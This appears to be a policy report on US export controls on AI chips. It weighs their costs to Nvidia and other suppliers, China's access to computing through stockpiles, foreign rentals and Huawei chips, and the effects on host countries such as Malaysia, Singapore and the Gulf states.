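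Cloud companies would bear the compliance costs first. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the current House bill, says they should expect more checks on customers and records of individual transactions, but it does not estimate the cost. For the industry as a whole, $200 million is small, since the largest cloud companies spent 300 times as much on Nvidia's data-centre products in a single quarter. The cost would weigh more on small neoclouds, and some providers might stop serving small customers. Because BIS's November rule already requires some of this work, a new statute would add less cost than it would have in 2024.

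The cost of losing a customer depends on how quickly the provider can replace it. If a provider had to end a Chinese company's contract for 1,000 H200s, each month the chips sat idle would cost it about $3.3 million in revenue at September's price. In a market where Nebius can raise its prices by a fifth, the provider might rent the chips out again within days, perhaps at a higher price. They could stand idle for months in a slack market, while the provider kept paying for the building and the loans. Neoclouds tend to borrow heavily to buy their chips, so the lost revenue would strain their finances sooner than Amazon's.

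### What earlier controls cost American suppliers

The most careful study of past controls is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It examines what happens to an American company when BIS restricts sales to one of its Chinese customers. The economists collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its restricted lists, and matched them with records of who supplied whom.

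They then compared each affected supplier with companies of about the same size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after. If revenue fell by 10 per cent at an affected supplier and by 4 per cent at its peers, the method would attribute the 6-point difference to the control. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole industry, such as a recession or a general tariff.

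The affected suppliers stopped selling to more customers than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. The economists suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that an unlisted customer would pass the goods on. The suppliers did not make up the loss elsewhere. Within three years, their number of American customers had not changed significantly, and their share of customers in Europe and allied Asian countries had not risen.

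Crosignani and colleagues tracked suppliers' share prices from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after, and subtracted the movement that standard models of the stock market would predict. Across 250 events and 156 suppliers, the remaining fall averaged 2.5 per cent, or $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar companies, and banks became less willing to lend to them. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which the economists read as a sign that the controls had not much changed the suppliers' long-term prospects.

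This is good evidence that controls hurt suppliers, but it applies only loosely to the 2026 bills. The study concerns bans on named customers, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act sets limits on a chip's performance. Its share price data end in 2022 and its supply records in 2023, before most of the AI boom. The $130 billion is the companies' total loss in market value over twelve years of listings, not a cash loss.

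The bigger difference is that Nvidia in 2026 can sell nearly everything that TSMC makes for it. Most of the suppliers in the study could presumably have made more of their product if there had been demand, so a lost customer was a lost sale. Each side's claim about the cost of a ban therefore depends on its claim about shortage. A ban costs Nvidia little and gives American buyers slightly more supply if chips are scarce, but it costs Nvidia a lot and gives those buyers nothing if chips are plentiful. Opponents who say both that there is no shortage and that the ban would hurt American chipmakers are consistent, but the 2026 data point to a shortage.

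Other figures in the debate add less evidence than they seem to. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a memo on the domestic effects of the controls, relies on the New York Fed study for its main findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. In 2019, the technology policy think tank ITIF forecast that broad controls on emerging technologies could cost American companies $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. That forecast covered a much wider set of products and predates BIS's controls on AI chips. American Action Forum cites estimates that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion in sales from American companies' losses, European companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion, but it doesn't state the period or restrictions the estimates assume.

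Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and parts it could no longer use after the administration suddenly required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It also reported $2.5 billion of H20 sales that it could not ship that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion more in the next. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million on its own chip for China. Much of this damage came from the surprise, since Nvidia had already ordered parts for a chip it expected to keep selling. A limit fixed in law with a set date would give companies time to run down their stock, so in this respect the bills could cost chipmakers less than another year of changing regulations.

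### Nvidia's sales without China

China provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, according to the American Action Forum. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that Nvidia would ship no more licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese data centres. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming none comes from data-centre computing in China.

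Nvidia's total revenue has still more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. A ban on sales to China would not reduce the revenue that Nvidia now plans on, but it would remove the chance of returning to that market. In August 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion that year to a company free to sell competitive products there. That figure overstates the loss during a shortage, because Nvidia would have had to supply many of those customers with chips that it instead sold to other buyers.

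Opponents of the bills say lost sales will mean less research. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto*, an opinion piece against the AI OVERWATCH Act, points out that roughly two-thirds of the revenue of leading American chipmakers comes from abroad and argues that this money pays for the next generation of chips. Most of that revenue is not at stake, however, because it includes sales to places such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan. It also includes sales to American companies that pay through overseas offices.

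Nvidia is not short of money for research either. Its results for the quarter to October show operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which cover research as well as sales and administration. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months, so it could have lost a sum equal to its research budget and still bought back shares.

The argument is stronger for other companies and for periods of weak demand. AMD got 24 per cent of its revenue from China in 2024 and has much less spare cash than Nvidia. Companies also decide how much to spend on a new chip partly by how many they hope to sell, so a smaller market can reduce research even at a firm with ample cash. And Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies. If demand for AI fell sharply, it would have to take many of those parts or pay to get out of the contracts, and sales to Chinese customers would become much more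 valuable to it. A ban would therefore cost Nvidia most when American buyers could easily get chips anyway.

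## Observed effects on Chinese AI training and chipmaking

Nvidia can manage without Chinese sales as long as other customers buy nearly everything it makes. Chinese developers have found it harder to do without Nvidia's chips, but no control since 2022 has cut off their supply. They have used chips they bought early, weaker chips that the rules allowed, chips they rent abroad and chips from Chinese makers. Smugglers and overseas subsidiaries have supplied more. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that BIS's May 2026 guidance on the subsidiaries lets data centres keep using the chips they already have.

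### Where the computing power comes from

The oldest source is chips bought before each rule took effect. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the developer DeepSeek, bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Three months later, Tencent said it had enough chips for at least two more generations of its main model. Nobody publishes how many of these chips remain. They are also losing value, since an A100 has only about a third of an H200's total processing performance (TPP).

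The H20 was the main chip that Nvidia could still sell in China after 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more than a million of them in 2024. A million H20s have only about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 150,000 H200s, though the gap is smaller when running finished models.

Rentals abroad are the hardest source of computing power to measure. When BIS restricted the practice in November 2026, it did not say how much computing power Chinese customers rent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies has forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 900,000 to 1.2 million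 chips. This forecast of lost sales is a better guide to the chips that operators were going to buy than to those that Chinese companies rent now.

Individual deals are better documented. Megaspeed served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has described three others:

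- In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there and wanted to train a model on the data.
- Later that year INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use 32 racks of Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought them.
- In March 2026 ByteDance was planning to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

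Huawei is the largest Chinese chipmaker. Its Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 12,500, or four-fifths of an H200's. It does less well in practice, reaching an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of an H100's performance when running language models, according to Hart (2026) in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

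### What a rental buys

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, which is what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the total is

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

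At September's price of $3.28 an hour for an H100, the rental would cost about $71 million.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 10,000 chips would take a little under ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 33,000 of the same chips would take 90 days. The table applies the same calculation to the reported deals, assuming that each of the 300 servers has eight H100-class chips and that every Blackwell chip is as fast as a B200.

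| Rental | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of BIS's 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site below the threshold | about 760 H200s | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | about 2,400 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | about 2,300 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
| The 10,000-chip example | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | about 36,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 108 |

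If ByteDance got all the chips in its plan, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A single Malaysian contract would then supply enough computing power to train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

That wouldn't make ByteDance equal to Anthropic. Kaplan's figure covers the training of a model that the company released, but developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Kaplan also credits most recent progress to better algorithms, which a company can't get by renting computing power. Still, a shortage of chips inside China does not by itself stop a rich Chinese company from doing a large training run.

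Smaller rentals can also be enough to train a good model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. A site with 760 H200s, just under the BIS threshold, could have done that run in five months. V3 would be far from the frontier now, but as training costs fall, the same 760 chips can produce a better model each year, so a fixed threshold becomes less restrictive over time.

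### The H20 ban of 2025 and its reversal

Policy changes provide a rough test of the controls' effects. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 stopped legal sales almost immediately, and the administration reversed it about three months later.

Anticipating the ban, Chinese companies ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. Nvidia booked $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to late April and sold none to China in the next quarter. After Washington reversed the ban, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth between August and October, roughly 1 per cent of what it had sold in the quarter of the ban. By then, Beijing had begun to discourage companies from buying the chips.

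Chinese companies continued training AI models, partly in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training new models in Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased steadily after the H20 restriction. DeepSeek stayed in China, where it had a large stock of Nvidia chips. The same newspaper had reported in August that DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia's for training because of persistent technical problems. In this case, the restriction seems to have moved training to other Nvidia chips more than to Huawei's.

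The ban was too short for its effect on Huawei's output to be clear. Making an advanced chip takes months, and building a factory takes years, so Huawei's production in 2025 depended mostly on earlier decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, in part because Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of chip silicon from TSMC through intermediaries.

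Several other things changed around the same time. DeepSeek's success in January had increased demand for chips to run models, Washington had restricted sales of fast memory to China in December 2024, and in April the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods to more than 100 per cent. The move to Southeast Asia is the effect most clearly connected with the H20 ban because it strengthened after April, although companies that could rent Blackwell chips there had a good reason to do so anyway.

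### The H200 opening of 2026

In January 2026 the US allowed Chinese buyers to purchase Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Six weeks later, on 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler called the shipments "trivial" in July.

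American licensing was not the main obstacle. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had applied to export 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington granted the licences within six months. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had their licences.

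Beijing held back most of the chips. In the summer it began to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For most of the chips that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

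The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and less than $0.9 billion worth in the quarter before, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. At $40,000 a chip, sales over the two quarters come to about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $24 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate may be much too high. The difference also matters to American buyers, because 600,000 H200s use enough silicon for 300,000 B200s. Either way, deliveries to the mainland look much smaller, with several large internet companies receiving about 10,000 chips each.

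Prices suggest that Chinese buyers wanted more chips. On 21 October a Chinese university's purchasing record listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000. A quote for an eight-chip server that month was about three times as high as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). One quote and one small purchase are a small sample, and memory prices may explain part of the rise, but companies with plenty of chips would be unlikely to pay such prices.

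Any effect on training was probably small in 2026, because the chips came late and in small numbers. The calculation above shows that ten thousand H200s are enough for a serious training run, but ByteDance had planned to rent several times as much computing power from a single operator in Malaysia.

The opening did not persuade Huawei to slow down either. In September it brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months and admitted that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). So few American chips were delivered in 2026 that the year was not a fair test of the administration's argument that large sales would hold Huawei back. It did show that Washington could not bring about large sales just by permitting them.

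### More Chinese chips, but still too few

One view is that the controls keep Chinese developers short of computing power. The other is that they speed up Chinese chipmaking and push developers to use chips more efficiently. There is good evidence from 2026 for both views, partly because a shortage gives a country a reason to build its own industry.

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Eric Xu of Huawei said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to establish, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart cites a projection that Huawei will have about 60 per cent of the market by the end of the year. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that analysts expect Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's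 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese makers will supply 90 per cent of the market.

But market share is a poor measure of output. If Nvidia leaves a market, the remaining sellers' share goes up even if they make no more chips. Growth rates can also mislead when they start from a small base. Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, increased its revenue by nearly 2,000 per cent in a year, to $183.9 million for the first half of 2026, by Hart's figures. It started from about $9 million, and the new total is roughly what Nvidia earned from licensed Chinese sales in one week of the October quarter.

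If Huawei met its 2026 plan, its 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would have a combined computing power of 7.5 billion TPP. Nvidia's data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October would amount to about 2.2 million chips at $50,000 each, or 77 billion TPP if they were all B200s. By this rough estimate, Huawei's planned output of its main chip for the year has about a tenth of the computing power Nvidia sold in three months. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out Huawei's other chips, but the gap would still be very large.

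Huawei's individual chips also lag behind Nvidia's. According to the specifications Huawei published in 2025, the Ascend 960 would perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 16,000. That is almost the same as the H200, which customers first received in 2024, but the 960 goes on sale in 2027. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them, and it now builds its own fast memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Large clusters need more electricity, which China can provide more easily than advanced chips.

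It is less clear how much of Huawei's progress is due to the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and would have supported its chipmakers in any case. But the controls gave those chipmakers large customers with no alternative, which subsidies could not. Alibaba or Tencent would have had little reason to put up with Huawei's software if Nvidia's chips had been freely available. Still, customers cannot make up for a lack of chipmaking equipment or fast memory, which US and allied controls also restrict. The controls have probably sped up Chinese investment and software work more than production.

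### Efficiency, distillation and the gap between models

People usually cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a twelfth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, and performed about as well. Some of the engineering responded directly to the export controls. The H800 had slower links between chips than the H100, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. This worked very well, but it used 15 per cent of those units on a problem that would have been less severe for an American developer with H100s.

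Most of the savings had other causes. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a kind of model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, and American researchers had developed the approach years earlier. American companies also have a strong incentive to cut training costs, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model on the same chips. Efficiency can therefore help a developer with few chips keep going, but it will not close the gap if competitors with more chips adopt the same methods.

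Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research on the next generation. Lin's account is persuasive because he specifies which work suffers. It also suggests that the controls may affect the number of experiments developers can run and the speed of their services, as well as the size of their largest training run.

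The performance gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly stable. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with individual lags of between 4 and 14 months. They were still some months behind in December. The gap has not grown steadily under the controls, as some of their supporters expected it to, but Chinese developers have not caught up either. The gap might have closed without the controls, but there is no way to test this.

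Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) makes the gap between American and Chinese models an even worse measure of China's chip supply. A developer can train on millions of answers from an American model, which saves much of the research needed to produce good training data. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of the chip bills deals with distillation. The better American models become, the more a Chinese developer can learn from their answers, so a chip control may widen the gap by less than the difference in computing power suggests.

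On balance, the evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence that the controls have backfired. High prices, Huawei's unmet demand and the developers' own accounts all suggest a shortage. But since January 2026 Beijing has caused part of it by turning away chips that Washington had licensed.

### Beijing's response

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, so a bill Congress had not passed was already affecting sales. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. The alleged risk also gave Beijing a convenient reason to steer buyers towards Huawei.

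In September 2025 the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and by November new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown researcher who worked on location checks, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The limited H200 imports of 2026 fit that account, because they supplied the companies that most needed training chips without reopening the rest of the market to Nvidia.

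Beijing has opposed the defence bill since its chip provisions first appeared. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 9 December, the day after the text came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China firmly opposed using the bill to carry "negative content" about China and called on Washington to honour the understandings between the two presidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026, *中国外交部：坚决反对美国防授权法案夹带涉华消极内容*).

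Beijing objects to a ban on chips that it has mostly refused to import. It had let in some H200s when its developers needed them, though, and the AI OVERWATCH Act could remove that option. The MATCH Act is probably a bigger worry for Beijing, since it would restrict the foreign machines that Huawei's suppliers need to make more chips.

Neither statement announced retaliation, although Beijing has retaliated before. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended their measures that November. The chip provisions could similarly strain the current truce.

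### What the defence bill would change for Chinese developers

The 18-month bar on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because BIS already refuses licences for those chips. It would mainly rule out a deal like the one for the H200. If Washington had licensed 879,868 B200s instead of H200s, and Beijing had let them in, China would have gained about 32 billion TPP, more than four times the planned 2026 output of Huawei's 910C. Beijing might have turned most of them away, as it did with the H200s, but Blackwell chips would be harder to refuse because Huawei has nothing close to them. The value of the bar depends on how likely such a deal is before mid-2028.

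A licence requirement for remote access would affect chips that Chinese developers appear to be using now. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and cites Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, as saying that the training may have taken place outside China. If so, Chinese developers have rented better chips than any Washington has been willing to let them buy. BIS's November rule already applies to the large rentals, and its stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The defence bill would make the requirement harder to drop, but BIS would still decide which licences to grant.

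If BIS refused most of them, Chinese developers would have to look elsewhere. This would mainly affect large training runs, since sites below the threshold could still run finished models. Some training would move to Huawei's chips, despite the problems DeepSeek had with them. Beijing could also release the H200s in Hong Kong. If there really are 600,000, they have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, seven times that of the cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. The AI OVERWATCH Act's pause would stop new shipments but could probably do little about chips already there. A strict American policy on rentals might therefore lead Beijing to accept the chips it has been refusing, at least until Huawei can make enough of its own.

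## Country cases: allies and the states that host data centres

Much of the computing power that Chinese developers rent is in Southeast Asia, so a stricter American policy on rentals also hurts the countries that host it. Malaysia has the most to lose. Singapore has little room for data centres but handles much of the trade in chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy chips on terms they negotiate with Washington. The Netherlands is a close ally whose main concern is chipmaking machines.

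### Malaysia: half its capacity for Chinese customers

Malaysian data centres have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) cites a much larger figure from the trade minister, Johari Ghani, who put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23.5 gigawatts. They can't be using that much now, because demand on peninsular Malaysia's entire grid peaks at a little over 20 gigawatts. The minister's figure presumably includes electricity that operators have reserved for future use. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators sign up early for large amounts of power to lock in the price, and that half of it is meant for Chinese clients.

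Half of 1.4 gigawatts is 700 megawatts. If each H200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that would run

700,000 ÷ 2 = 350,000 chips.

This is an upper limit, since the same buildings also run online shops and social media.

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The total for 2026, including cloud computing, reached RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) by the end of September. The third quarter added only about RM28 billion, compared with an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. Approvals vary widely from quarter to quarter, but the slowdown came before the events of November, so the new American rule can't have caused all the data-centre industry's troubles.

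Lenders reacted before the rule came out. By 13 November, three days before BIS released it, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia cloud partner, had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. After the release, Mustaffa's former project manager thought up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, also expected less demand for AI computing in the region, with Malaysia hit hardest, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

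Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated with Washington. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, though not to bring them in. On 12 November 2026 it said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later Johari said that operators should comply with the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After BIS moved to blacklist Megaspeed and its affiliates, his ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to serve them.

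These steps deal much better with chips leaving Malaysia than with Chinese customers using them there. Malaysian rules do not make data centres disclose their users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, but a partner with 10,000 H200s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Those chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 77 million, more than six times the level at which BIS now requires a licence.

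American companies are probably Malaysia's best alternative to Chinese customers. Because the November rule exempts American companies from the licence requirement for Malaysia, Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor with chips more easily than Malaysia's YTL can. The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for trusted US operators would favour American companies in a similar way. Malaysia might therefore keep many of its data centres but lose some of the local ownership.

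### The plan for two national systems

Malaysia is also planning a national AI project, worth RM2 billion ($480 million), to give it more control over its own data. A Bloomberg report of 9 December 2026, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), described preparations for two separate systems, one involving American technology and the other Chinese. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in late October to ask that American companies have a part in the project. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish that anyone has started building either system.

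Malaysia has split its 5G networks between suppliers before. Sweden's Ericsson built the first national network, and the operator of the second chose China's Huawei and ZTE.

The project is small compared with the commercial industry. Even if Malaysia spent the entire budget on chips at $50,000 each, it would get 9,600 of them, less than 3 per cent of the upper limit calculated above for the Chinese market. The plan is better evidence of how the government wants to spread its political risk than of what data-centre companies will buy.

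### Singapore: a trading hub with few chips

Singapore has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but it is short of land and power and has restricted new construction. It matters to American enforcement mainly because so many companies buy through it. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue, but less than 2 per cent of its shipments by value went there. A multinational can pay from its Singapore office for servers it installs in Japan, so the difference is not evidence of smuggling.

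Singapore could lose some of this trade if the Chip Security Act made every intermediary account for the chips, because suppliers might then prefer to deal directly with the final user. The act could also help Singapore, since reliable records would let honest distributors show where the chips went.

Singapore does not treat a breach of another country's export rules as a crime in itself, so prosecutors charged the three men in the server case with fraud. Fraud charges work when somebody has lied to a supplier, but they would be much less useful against a company that told the truth and rented chips to a Chinese customer. US cooperation has also been a problem. Teoh reports that the Singapore authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 inquiry that included Megaspeed.

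Singapore has few alternatives to American chips for large-scale training, but it has mixed American and Chinese technology elsewhere. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme that had earlier used Meta's Llama, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A country can therefore run Chinese models on American chips, and hardware controls do little to prevent that.

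### The Gulf: chips in return for investment and security

BIS has required licences for chip exports to the Gulf states since 2023, so these states have had to negotiate for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

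In return, the Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. G42 had already sold its Chinese holdings and begun removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

The licences came slowly and for fewer chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received permission that September to send the Emirates the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. Later that month Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip is at least as fast as a B200, the allowance for one company comes to

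35,000 × 36,000 ≈ 1.26 billion TPP.

That is 1.6 times the general ceiling that the abandoned AI Diffusion rule would have set for a whole middle-tier country over three years.

Saudi Arabia's plans are on a similar scale. In November 2025 Humain said it expected to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. Its main alternatives to Nvidia are AMD and Qualcomm, which are also American, so Humain would still be subject to US licensing if it bought from them.

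The AI OVERWATCH Act's bans would not apply to either country, since neither is a country of concern. But its exemption for trusted US operators would let Microsoft send chips to its own building in Abu Dhabi without the usual licence, while G42 would still need one. The Emirates would get computing power sooner, but less of it would belong to an Emirati company. Location checks could help G42 show that its chips had stayed in Abu Dhabi, but the US government would also want to know who was renting them.

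The Gulf agreements show that the US government will approve large chip sales to buyers outside its closest alliances. The buyers promised to invest money, meet security conditions and distance themselves from Huawei all at once, so it is unclear which promise persuaded the government. Few middle-income countries could match the investment.

### Allies in an American queue

A US-buyers-first rule affects allies very differently depending on whether it covers them. Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 chips a month, has unfilled American orders for 300,000, and receives new American orders for another 100,000 each month. A Dutch company then orders 4,000 chips.

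The Dutch company waits about three months in an ordinary queue. Under the first version of the GAIN AI Act, which covered all foreign buyers, Nvidia could not have certified that it had no American backlog, because the backlog would never have shrunk, so the Dutch company would have waited until American demand fell. The later version covered only countries of concern, so the company would have kept its ordinary place and might have moved up if Nvidia had to turn away Chinese orders.

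The BIS rule of January 2026 protects American orders from delay, but not orders from allies such as the Netherlands or Japan. In a shortage, a sale to China that the rule allows could make an allied buyer wait longer.

Allied governments seem to have said little in public about either version of the GAIN AI Act, perhaps because the wider one did not last long. Their reaction to the AI Diffusion rule is a better guide to how they would respond to being ranked below other allies. That rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top group and capped the number of advanced AI chips that the others, including Poland, could buy. The European Commission objected at once, calling the Union "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and Polish ministers also protested.

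In August 2025 the European Union said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, or about 800,000 chips at $50,000 each. This was a declaration of intent, not an order. The Union also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and Washington promised to try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place.

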